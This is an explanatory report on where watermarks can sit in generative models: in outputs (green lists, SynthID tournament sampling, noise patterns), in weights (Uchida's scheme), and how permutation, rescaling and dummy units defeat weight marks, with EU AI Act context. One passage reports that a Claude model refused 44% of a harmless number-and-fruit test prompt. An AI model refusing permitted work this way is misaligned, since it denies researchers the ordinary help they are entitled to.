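# Where to embed a watermark in a generative model: outputs, weights, triggered behaviour or dynamics

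## What a model watermark is and the four places it can sit

A model watermark is a signal deliberately placed in a machine-learning model or its output so that someone with a secret key can detect it later. This report covers generative models, which produce text, pictures, sound or video. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, while copying a finished model's file costs almost nothing. Developers therefore want to be able to recognise their own models once they no longer control them, whereas regulators and readers want to tell machine-made text and pictures from the rest.

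The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. Thirteenth-century papermakers fixed thin wire patterns to their moulds, which left a design in each sheet that identified the mill. By the eighteenth century, currency printers used watermarks to prevent forgery, as Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content. In the 1990s, engineers applied the idea to digital images and sound. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, then put a mark in the parameters of a neural network, by their own account for the first time. They took most of their requirements from image watermarking but changed two. The mark must preserve the network's performance rather than a picture's appearance, and it should survive further training and compression of the model rather than cropping and resizing. A year later, Adi,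 Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers to give wrong labels to a secret set of inputs and used those errors as the mark.

### Weights, sampling and outputs

A generative model consists of weights, a sampling procedure and outputs. The weights are the numbers set during training, often billions of them. The sampling procedure is the program that combines the weights with some randomness to make new outputs, which are the finished texts, pictures or recordings.

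A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. The model turns each token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. From the result it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The sampling procedure usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, though it can also take the most likely one. It then appends the token to the text, and the process repeats. At most points in a text, several tokens would do about equally well, which leaves room for a hidden signal, but there is almost no room when a prompt permits only one correct reply.

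Many image generators start from noise. In a flow-matching model, the kind that Wang (2026) studies in *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes*, a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. At time 0 the program fills the list with random values, and at time 1 it should hold a picture. In between, the network supplies a velocity field v(x, t): for any half-formed picture x and any time t, it gives the direction and speed at which each of the 3,072 numbers should change. Generation means following the equation

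dx/dt = v(x, t)

from start to finish. With 100 steps, the number Wang mostly uses, the program computes the velocity, adds a hundredth of it to the picture, and repeats. Training is simple to describe. Take some noise x₀ and a real picture x₁, blend them into (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and train the network to predict x₁ − x₀, the straight line from one to the other. Many pairs of noise and picture can pass through the same blend, so the network learns the average direction. Diffusion models, a related family, also get from noise to picture in small steps.

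### Making a key, embedding, verifying

Adi and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three procedures. The first generates a secret key for marking and another key for verification. The second takes a model and the marking key and returns a marked model. The third takes both keys and a suspect model and returns yes or no. At a minimum, the third must return yes for every model that the second has marked with the same keys. Adi and colleagues also set harder conditions. The marked model must perform its task as well as it did before marking. A thief who knows the method must not be able to remove the mark while keeping the model accurate, or to use the owner's verification key to claim the model. Nobody should be able to prepare keys in advance that would let them claim models they have never seen.

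For marks on content, the embedding procedure runs each time the model generates something, and verification takes a text or an image instead of a model. Zhao and colleagues also separate zero-bit marks, which can only be present or absent, from multi-bit marks, which carry a message, a string of bits such as a customer number. Uchida and colleagues had already suggested giving each recipient of a model a different mark, so that the owner could trace a leaked copy to its original recipient.

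Researchers use two scores to measure how accurately a message is read. Bit accuracy is the share of individual bits read correctly, which would be 50% by chance. Message recovery is the share of attempts in which the whole message is read correctly. Wang embedded messages of increasing length in an image model at a fixed signal strength. At 64 bits, bit accuracy was 99.9% and message recovery was 93.5%. At 128 bits, bit accuracy was still 97%, but message recovery fell to 1%. Even a small error rate per bit has this effect on long messages. If each of 128 bits independently has a 97% chance of being right, all of them are right in about one attempt in fifty. A damaged message can still count as evidence, because random guessing gets 24 or more of 32 bits right only about 0.35% of the time.

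That last figure is a false-positive rate, the probability that an unmarked model or text passes the test for a given claim. If the claim requires all L bits to match, and the key is random and independent of the clean model, Wang's formula gives a rate of 2 to the power of −L. Five bits give 3.1%, which is too high for any serious dispute, and 32 bits give about two in ten billion. Wang tried 10,000 fresh keys on an unmarked model. The five-bit claims passed at 3.10% and 3.16% under two ways of coding the message. No 32-bit claim passed, which fits the formula, but 10,000 trials can only rule out rates above 0.03%.

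These rates are averages over all the keys an owner might draw at random, but an owner draws only one. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of keys never flag a human-written text and each of the rest flags 10% of them. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but an owner who draws one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%. In the paper's tests of existing content watermarks with an advertised rate of 1%, the actual rate exceeded 40% for some keys on some kinds of content. These experiments concern content, but a claim to own a model rests on the same kind of average.

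### Watermarks and fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies a model by a trait that nobody deliberately embedded, such as statistics of its weights or its habits in answering a set of probe questions. The examiner measures how closely the suspect model resembles the original in that trait. Liu and colleagues distinguish this comparison from watermarking, which requires a deliberate intervention and a key. An owner who never marked a model can still look for its fingerprint after a theft, but resemblance is a matter of degree, so the conclusion is probabilistic. A mark the owner chose in advance can instead give a test with a calculable error rate, subject to the caveat about keys.

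Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues note that one group used the name "instructional fingerprinting" and another "backdoor watermarking" for the same technique, in which secret inputs trigger a planted response. Xu and colleagues use "model fingerprinting" for both planted marks, which they call "invasive", and natural traits, which they call "intrinsic". A planted signal with a key is a watermark whatever its authors call it. The distinction between planted signals and natural traits matters in a dispute because only a planted signal shows that somebody had the model before its release.

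### Where a text came from, and where a model came from

People who ask for "AI watermarks" may want to establish content provenance, which means showing that a given text, image or recording came from a certain model. Or they may want to establish model ownership, which means showing that a given model is copied or descended from another.

Provenance is the use of watermarks that has legal backing. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and this requirement took effect in August 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). In the same month, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would produce watermarked text (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*). OpenAI followed with a plan to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API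 Opt-In*). Google already marks text from Gemini.

Ownership disputes are about where a model came from. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, which an employee of a business partner had leaked. Later that year a team released Llama3-V, a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit. The team acknowledged this and withdrew the model. A mark in Gemini's prose would not help in either case, because no one was asking who had written a text. A mark in a model's weights, in turn, cannot show whether a student wrote an essay. Some output marks can serve both purposes because they are "radioactive", meaning that a model trained on marked text or pictures picks up a detectable trace of the mark.

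### The four places

An output-level watermark sits in the generated text, image or sound. The provider uses the key to slightly bias the choice of words or alter the image, and later looks for that change in samples found anywhere.

A weight-level watermark sits in the model's numerical parameters. During training, the owner pushes secret sums of the weights above or below zero, with each sum encoding one bit of the message. The owner later reads the message by recomputing the sums.

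A trigger-based watermark sits in the model's responses to a few secret inputs. The owner trains the model to respond to these inputs in an unusual way, then sends them to a suspect model and compares the responses.

A dynamics-level watermark sits in the learned process that turns noise into a finished sample. Wang adds a faint keyed push to the velocity field and reverses its direction halfway through generation, so that much of its effect on the final picture cancels. Averaging velocities from many queries then recovers the watermark's message.

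A watermark is classified by where the owner reads it. Some methods alter a model's weights so that every picture it makes carries a signal. These are output-level marks, because the owner needs only the picture to read them. The last of the four places, the dynamics, applies to fewer models than the others. A language model that draws one token after another has no velocity field to mark, and Wang's experiments cover only image and audio generators.

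### Four suspects

Suppose a company owns an image generator, the source, and has marked it. Some months later it faces four suspects.

- Suspect A is a file of weights on a public site. The name is new, but the company believes the weights are its own.
- Suspect B is a paid service. Behind it, the company believes, runs a fine-tuned copy of the source, but customers can only send requests and receive pictures.
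- Suspect C is a new model that a competitor has trained on pictures from the source.
- Suspect D is a set of pictures in circulation, with no model in sight.

Miqu was an example of suspect A. Llama3-V resembles suspect B because someone had adapted another team's model, but unlike B, it was open to inspection. Suspects A, B and C raise questions of ownership, while D raises one of provenance.

Suspect models also differ in how they were copied. The crudest way is to take the weights unchanged, but a more careful copier alters them. Fine-tuning shifts the weights by training the model further on new data. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and rounding (also called quantisation) stores each with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. These changes need not be hostile. In 2017, Uchida and colleagues listed fine-tuning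 and compression as the threats to expect because ordinary users do both, and a legitimate customer may erase a mark without knowing it exists. A thief who suspects a mark will try to attack it directly.

Suspect C is a new model, the student, which the copier trains to imitate what the source produces, without taking the source's weights. This is distillation, and the security literature calls it model extraction when the copier does it without permission through a public interface. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the attacker queries the target, trains a substitute on the responses, and uses what the substitute has learned to choose better queries. A student may learn from finished outputs alone or, if the interface exposes them, from internal predictions such as velocities. A student trained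 on internal predictions has far more information to learn from, and may copy the watermark too.

A watermark in one model will not appear in an equally good model that a rival trains from scratch on independent data. Adi and colleagues exclude that case from their definition of a mark that is hard to remove, along with the case of a thief who destroys the mark by ruining the model. The definition still covers the copies worth making, which keep most of the source model's quality at a fraction of its cost.

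Three tests separate the four places. The ownership test is whether a detected mark supports the claim that this model came from that owner, over the alternatives of chance, a forged key or a second mark added later. The black-box verification test is whether the company can read the mark without the suspect's weights. Suspect A hands them over, B does not, and D has none to give. The copying test is whether the mark survives fine-tuning, pruning, rounding or merging, and whether it passes into a student model. A mark can do well on one test and fail another. For instance, if the company's sampling program writes the mark into each picture, whoever runs suspect A can produce unmarked pictures by using a different program.

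## Marks in the generated text or image

A language model's sampling program draws a random token at nearly every step, and an image generator starts from random noise. An output-level watermark uses a secret key to determine part of this randomness, so the resulting text or image agrees with the key more often than an unmarked one would. This does not require changing the model's weights.

### Green lists

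Much of the later work on text starts from a method by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, the sampling program takes four steps:

1. It feeds the previous token and the key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is the same every time for the same input.
2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and puts a fraction γ of it, say half, on a green list. The rest goes on a red list.
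3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities with softmax and draws a token as usual.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If a green word and a red word are the only candidates and equally likely, this raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. If the red word starts with a 99% chance, the green word's chance rises only from 1% to about 7%. The watermark therefore mostly affects the text where several words are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens, which is easier to analyse but can rule out "Obama" after "Barack".

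Anyone with the key can test a text without running the model. The detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should land on green about γT times in T tokens. The test statistic gives the surplus in standard deviations, where G is the number of green tokens:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the surplus is 30 and z is about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would exceed, so this text counts as marked. The same 65% share of green tokens would give a z of only 3 in a text of 100 tokens, but 9.5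 in one of 1,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark by having a small language model continue news articles for 200 tokens, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. The average text had about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts at the threshold of 4. It caught every text in the three quarters of the sample where the model had the most freedom in choosing tokens. The texts it missed were typically passages that the model had memorised and was repeating almost word for word.

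The error rate is calculated as if each token were independent, which isn't true when a text repeats itself. If the key puts "Obama" on the green list after "Barack", every mention of the full name adds another green token, and a human-written biography could trigger a false alarm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once, or hashing more than one preceding token so that repeats become rarer. Phrases that are common across many texts cause a similar problem, because the key determines whether they count as green in all of those texts. This may partly explain why Dao and colleagues found such different false-positive rates from key to key.

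### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the bonus for green tokens with a knockout tournament. In a three-round tournament, the program draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, and a likely token may be drawn more than once. The key and the last few tokens, usually four, determine a value of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary in each round. The program pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first-round value from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then compares the four winners in pairs on their second-round values, and the last two on their third-round values. The final winner becomes the next token.

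Dathathri and colleagues use thirty rounds. Drawing every candidate would take more than a billion per token, so the program calculates the winner's probabilities directly. To test a text, the detector recomputes the zeros and ones for each token and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because the rounds tend to select tokens with ones. The early rounds provide the most information, since the candidates left in later rounds are often copies of the same word.

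A single round is simple enough to work out by hand. Let p(x) be the model's probability for word x, g(x) its value in this round, and G the total probability of all words whose value is 1. After the round, the probability of x is

p′(x) = p(x) · [1 + g(x) − G]

If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance, and the key assigns 1 to "grey" and 0 to "overcast", the chance of "grey" rises to 75%, because "overcast" is chosen only when both draws produce it. If the values are swapped, the chance of "grey" falls to 25%, and if they are equal, it stays at 50%.

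### What "distortion-free" means

Researchers call a watermark distortion-free when the probabilities, averaged over all the keys an owner might have drawn, equal those of the unmarked model. A tournament round is distortion-free because each word has an even chance of receiving a 1. On average, g(x) and G are therefore both one half, so they cancel and p′(x) averages to p(x). The same holds for every further round.

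The green list changes the model's word probabilities even when averaged over many keys. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and each has an even chance of being green. With δ at 2, the likelier word has a 98.5% chance of being chosen when it alone is green, 55% when only the other word is, and 90% when both or neither are. Its average is about 83%, so over many keys the model produces likely words a little less often and unlikely words a little more often. One round of the tournament gives 99%, 81% and 90% in the same three cases, which averages exactly 90%. *BiMark* (2025) describes a green-list variant that removes the bias by using a coin flip to determine the green list.

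However, an owner uses only one of the possible keys, and with a fixed key, the same four preceding tokens always produce the same preference. If a service answered the same question a thousand times, "grey" might appear far more often than it should at one point in the sentence. SynthID-Text reduces the problem by leaving a token unmarked if the run of tokens before it has already occurred, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains. This extends the guarantee from single tokens to a whole response, but it does not remove the pattern across many responses.

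Desyatirikov looked for that pattern in Claude without having the key, by asking models to write out a forty-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit, which should not affect the choice. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked, the probability of the favoured fruit moved by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. On two other Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time, it moved by 7 and 12 points. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more than others. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift as large as Fable's. After Anthropic began marking the two comparison models, one of them developed a shift of the same size and pattern as Fable's, without any refusals, which is stronger evidence.

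Cryptographers use a stricter standard called undetectability. A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked outputs from unmarked ones, even after collecting many of them. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) attributes this definition to Christ, Gunn and Zamir. A test like Desyatirikov's would not detect such a watermark.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's trial on live Gemini traffic, which found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between marked and unmarked answers. Anthropic's internal tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?*, compared a range of text watermarks and found moderate to significant losses in usefulness, which varied with the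 type of mark and the model. These findings can both be true, because a method that shifts probabilities on average loses some usefulness that a distortion-free method should preserve, at least on any single answer.

### Text with few choices

Entropy measures how open a choice is. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, while a choice weighted 99 to 1 has 0.08 bits. Anthropic's example of a closed choice is "2 + 2 =", which has one good continuation and so leaves no alternatives for a watermark to choose between.

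Tournament sampling shows how quickly the signal fades. Let c be the probability that two independent draws give the same word. The average first-round value of the winner is then

1/2 + (1 − c)/4

For an even choice between two words, c is 0.5 and the average is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, c is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505. The excess over unmarked text is then 25 times smaller. Because random noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the text's length, a detector that relied on this round alone would need over 600 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence. Real text mixes uncertain and nearly certain word choices, so a few fixed phrases in a long essay don't prevent detection, but a list of dates or boilerplate code may never carry enough signal.

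Earlier undetectable schemes that also tolerate substantial editing needed many high-entropy tokens, and the entropy required grew with the size of the vocabulary. Mazor and colleagues construct one that needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, whatever the vocabulary size. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, it withstands random replacement of just under half the tokens in a long enough passage. The guarantee does not cover replacements chosen by an attacker.

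They also explain why nobody should expect much more at one bit per token. If every token in a text is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, an editor who changes up to half the tokens can turn it into any of at least half of all possible texts of that length. Either some of those edits destroy the mark, or the detector must accept at least half of all random texts as marked, which makes it useless.

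### Patterns in the starting noise

Image generators offer a different place to apply the key, the starting noise. A flow-matching model that adds no further randomness after that noise can run its equation backwards. Starting from a finished picture, it subtracts the velocities step by step and arrives at roughly the noise the picture came from. Many diffusion models can be inverted in a similar way.

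Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) used this in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*. Their program puts the starting noise through a Fourier transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. It replaces the values near the centre of the transformed grid, which represent the broadest waves, with a secret pattern of concentric rings. It then reverses the transform and generates the picture in the usual way. The rings are not visible in the picture, because they shaped the noise from which the whole picture was generated.

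To read the mark, the owner runs the generation backwards, transforms the recovered noise and compares the central region with the secret pattern. The match is never exact, because the owner usually does not know the prompt and small errors build up over the backward steps. But in an unmarked picture the region should look like ordinary noise, so the owner can calculate how likely such a picture would be to match this closely by chance. The ring shape helps when someone has rotated the picture, because rotating a picture rotates its waves, and rotation leaves a ring unchanged.

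Tree-Ring starts every picture made with one key from noise containing the same rings. The noise therefore no longer follows the distribution on which the model was trained, and someone who collects enough pictures may notice the shared pattern. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using the key and a message to set only the sign of each starting number, leaving its size to chance. Encryption makes the signs look like coin flips, so the noise for any one picture has the ordinary distribution. In the standard setup, 16,384 starting numbers carry 64 copies of a 256-bit message. The detector recovers the noise, decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote on each bit. Even if each copy of a bit has only a 70% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the vote is right more than 99.9% of the time.

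However, the encryption has to change from picture to picture, or the same signs will recur. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) instead takes the signs from a pseudorandom code. According to Mazor and colleagues, who use such codes for text, a codeword is indistinguishable from random bits without the key, but the owner can use the key to recover it even after some of the bits have changed. Each picture gets a new codeword, and the owner can recover all of them with the same key.

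All three image methods can detect the mark given only a picture, but detection requires running the generator, or a close substitute, backwards. A green-list detector needs no model. A provider can also add a mark by altering the pixels of a finished picture, which works with any generator.

### After cropping, editing and paraphrase

A text watermark is spread over many tokens, so editing weakens it gradually. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider 1,000 tokens from the strict version of their watermark, in which every token starts out green. Changing one token can turn it red, and can also turn the next token red by altering that token's list. An editor who knew the lists could therefore produce at most 400 red tokens with 200 changes. The remaining 600 green tokens would still give a z-score of 6.3. An editor who did not know the lists would produce about 200 red tokens.

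Softer marks exceed the detection threshold by a smaller margin, so fewer edits can make them undetectable. In the example with 130 green tokens out of 200, suppose an editor replaces one token in ten at random. A token still counts towards the mark only if both it and its predecessor are intact, which holds for 81% of them. The expected surplus falls from 30 to about 24, and z from 4.2 to 3.4, below the threshold. If the green list depended on four preceding tokens, the same edits would leave only 59% of positions intact. Longer contexts reduce repetition and make the pattern harder to spot from outside, but also easier to damage by accident.

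Mixing marked text with human-written text has a similar effect. If someone pastes those 200 marked tokens into 800 human-written ones, the document should have about 530 green tokens out of 1,000, which gives a z-score of 1.9. A detector can find the marked passage by testing shorter stretches separately, but it must raise its threshold because each extra test is another chance for a false alarm.

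Paraphrase and translation damage a mark more than scattered edits do because they replace most of the tokens along with their neighbours. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that mark the meaning of whole sentences instead of single tokens. The program generates several candidate sentences and keeps one whose meaning falls in a region the key favours. These marks survive rewording better but need more computation for every answer.

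Watermarks in images survive everyday handling better than those in text. A mark in the starting noise affects the whole image, so enough of it usually remains to be read after moderate compression, blurring or cropping. Regenerating the image with another model damages the mark more, much as paraphrasing damages a mark in text. In either medium, failing to find a mark is weak evidence of where the content came from.

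### Claude's watermark and the EU's marking duty

Anthropic explained its text watermark on 14 August 2026. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, in which the key and a few preceding words determine choices that would otherwise depend on an ordinary random number. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew the digits could recognise the game from its moves. The watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

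Anthropic says it can use the key to estimate only how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text. The result cannot confirm that a human wrote something, identify another company's model, or distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. Results are weak for short passages, factual passages and most code. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human draft, it may change too few words to leave a detectable mark. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas are someone else's.

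Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control the randomness of word choice. The detector is in private preview, open to eligible groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that must check their own output. Image files from Claude carry signed metadata instead of a hidden mark, and taking a screenshot or changing the format can remove the metadata. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI used both metadata and SynthID on supported images by August and had added SynthID to supported audio on 31 July.

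Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act prompted much of this activity. It requires synthetic audio, images, video and text to be marked using a technical solution that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. It also lists exemptions, including source code, standard editing and output that passes only between machines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

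The law does not specifically require watermarks. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the rules for providers. Signatories must generally protect images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must apply to any such text longer than 200 tokens.

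The Code states that marks in texts of this length may be less reliable, and it allows providers to compensate by restricting the detector to verified experts. With a green-list watermark, for example, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens passes the threshold, but a text of the same length with more predictable wording might have only 115. Its z-score would be 2.1, which about one in sixty unmarked texts would also reach.

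### The four suspects

Output marks are designed for cases like suspect D, a set of pictures with no model available to examine. If the company marked its pictures when it generated them, it can test each picture in the set with its key and its own generator. Marks in the other three places don't help here, because reading them requires the model's weights, the ability to query it, or access to the generating process.

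A positive result is strongest when there was already reason to suspect the picture or text. Phan and colleagues give the example of a platform that screens everything. Suppose one document in a thousand carries a mark, and the detector catches 90% of marked documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million documents, it would flag 900 marked ones and 999 unmarked ones, so more than half the alarms would be false. A company that tests a hundred pictures from one account can have much stronger evidence, because it can combine the results from all of them. It must still allow for forged marks, which an attacker can place in content the model never made.

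A green list, a tournament or a ring pattern does not help with suspects A and B, because it is part of the sampling program and does not come with the weights. The exception is if B's service has no copy of the model and secretly forwards its customers' requests to the company's own interface, in which case its pictures will carry the company's mark. That would expose a reseller who breaks the terms of use, but it would not show that anyone had stolen the weights.

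Developers usually respond by training the mark into the weights, so that the model produces marked outputs with an ordinary sampling program, as Stable Signature does for images. Such a mark can reach A and B, but Phan and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning or merging can weaken it.

Suspect C may carry a trace of the mark if it was a radioactive one, even though the competitor runs its own sampling program.

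## Marks in the weights

Someone who copies a model can replace its sampling code but must keep the weights, or something close to them. Uchida and colleagues published a scheme for marking the weights in 2017, and most later schemes build on it.

### Reading bits from signs

The owner picks one layer of the network and writes its weights as a list w of M numbers. The key is a secret matrix X with M columns and one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching entry in row j and adds up the products:

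b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji · w_i ≥ 0, otherwise b_j = 0

If three weights are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 and the key row is (1, 1, −1), the sum is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. This is positive, so the bit is 1.

Uchida and colleagues worked with a small image classifier. In their main tests, the chosen layer had 64 filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across the picture. They averaged the filters into one, which left 576 numbers, and drew every entry of the key from a normal distribution.

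With a key of this kind, each row is equally likely to give a positive or a negative sum on an unmarked model, whatever its weights. The false-positive rate is therefore 2^−L again, or about two in ten billion for 32 bits and one in 10^77 for the 256 bits that Uchida and colleagues usually embedded. However, someone who looks at the weights before choosing a key can pick one that produces the desired bits from an unmarked model.

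### Training the message in

To write the message, the owner adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

E = E₀ + λ · E_R

E₀ is the ordinary training error, λ sets the strength of the mark, and E_R measures how far the sums are from the message. A function called the sigmoid first turns each sum into a number y_j between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a sum of zero. The penalty is then

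E_R = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

In the three-weight example, suppose the message bit is 1. The sum of 0.1 has the right sign, but y is only 0.52 and the penalty is 0.64. Training therefore raises the first two weights and lowers the third, which moves the sum further above zero. That margin protects the bit when the weights later shift a little. In the 2017 tests, the mark survived fairly heavy fine-tuning and pruning.

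The penalty did not noticeably harm the classifier, which mislabelled 7.97% of test pictures with a 256-bit mark and 8.04% without one. Uchida and colleagues also tried simpler keys that stored each bit in a single weight or in the difference between two. These gave error rates of 8.21% and 8.37%, and they visibly distorted the distribution of the weights, which could alert a thief. A random key spreads each bit over all 576 numbers and caused no visible distortion.

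Large networks have many settings of the weights that work about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also encodes the message. Changing the weights after training, without regard to the task, harms accuracy much more. When Uchida and colleagues did this strongly enough to get all 256 bits right, the error rate rose to 10.57%. A further round of training with the penalty gave an error rate of 7.70%, compared with 7.66% for the same round without it. An owner can therefore mark a model that has already been trained. The message should be shorter than the list of weights, because with more bits than weights there may be no setting that gives every bit the right sign.

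The method also works on generators. Wang adapted it to put 32 bits into a flow-matching image model and read them all back. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures was 0.3% higher for the marked model than for the unmarked one.

### The same network in a different order

The main objection to weight marks is that one network can be written down in many ways. Suppose the three weights belong to connections from three hidden units, the small calculators inside a network whose outputs feed the next layer. If their outputs are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the next layer computes

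0.4h₁ − 0.2h₂ + 0.1h₃

Now a thief swaps the first and third units, along with all their connections. The next layer adds the same three terms in a different order, so every output of the network stays the same. But the file lists the weights as 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, so the owner's key row gives 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.5, and the bit changes from 1 to 0.

This is a function-preserving change, and so is rescaling. Many networks use hidden units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A thief can halve all the numbers flowing into such a unit and double the weights leading out of it without affecting the result. Doing this to the second unit turns −0.2 into −0.4, so the sum becomes −0.1 and the bit flips again.

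The order of the filters in a layer is arbitrary, so Uchida and colleagues averaged the weights over the filters. The average doesn't depend on the order of the marked layer's own filters, but each filter also has a separate set of weights for every channel, or unit, of the previous layer. If a thief reorders those channels, the averaged weights change places.

To measure the effect on the marked image generator, Wang applied 20 permutations to its internal channels. The network normalises its channels in groups, so each permutation moved whole groups and shuffled the channels inside them to keep the network's function intact. The weight mark's bit accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 55%, close to chance, and none of the 20 readings gave the whole message. Wang applied the same permutations to a generator with a mark in its velocity field, and the watermark reader recovered all 32 bits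 every time. The velocities changed by at most 0.0000014.

The experiment used one small generator, but the same algebra applies to any network with interchangeable units. A thief can reorder the units without training data or any loss of quality, but has to do so deliberately. A leaked file that someone only uploads under a new name, as happened with Miqu, would keep the order of its units and therefore its mark.

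### Dummy units

A thief can also change the number of units. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, added "dummy neurons" that leave a network's outputs unchanged. The simplest have outgoing weights of zero, but an examiner would soon notice them. Two other kinds are harder to spot:

- A clique is a group of new units with identical inputs whose outgoing weights cancel. Two of them might have outgoing weights of 0.7 and −0.7.
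- A split replaces one real unit with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original. A weight of 0.4 might become 0.9 and −0.5.

The attack then shuffles and rescales the units so that the dummies look like the rest. It needs no training, no data and no knowledge of the watermark. Uchida and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a severe change to a network's layout might make their mark impossible to detect.

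Yan and colleagues added dummy units to networks marked with nine published schemes, some of which read the mark from the network's internal activity instead of its weights. Most of the programs that read the marks could not run on the altered models, because the list of weights no longer fitted the key. The researchers trimmed the layers back to size by removing the units with the smallest weights, but the messages still came out scrambled. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% dummy units defeated the ownership test. The marked version of Uchida's network classified 91.55% of pictures correctly both before and after the attack. One of the nine models was an image generator. Its quality score also stayed the same, but at most 56% of its message bits still matched.

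### Putting the units back

An obvious defence against permutation is to return the units to the order they had when the owner embedded the mark, and then read it. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) proposed a procedure for this in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*. *Find the Lady* (2023) also restores the order of permuted units, and recovered a weight mark that the permutation had made unreadable.

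Canonical ordering is a related idea in which the owner sorts the units by a fixed rule before embedding the mark and again before reading it. If the rule is to list outgoing weights from largest to smallest, the three-weight network always gives (0.4, 0.1, −0.2), however a thief has reordered the units. A rule this simple would be fragile, because fine-tuning can make two similar units trade places and rescaling can change the ranking.

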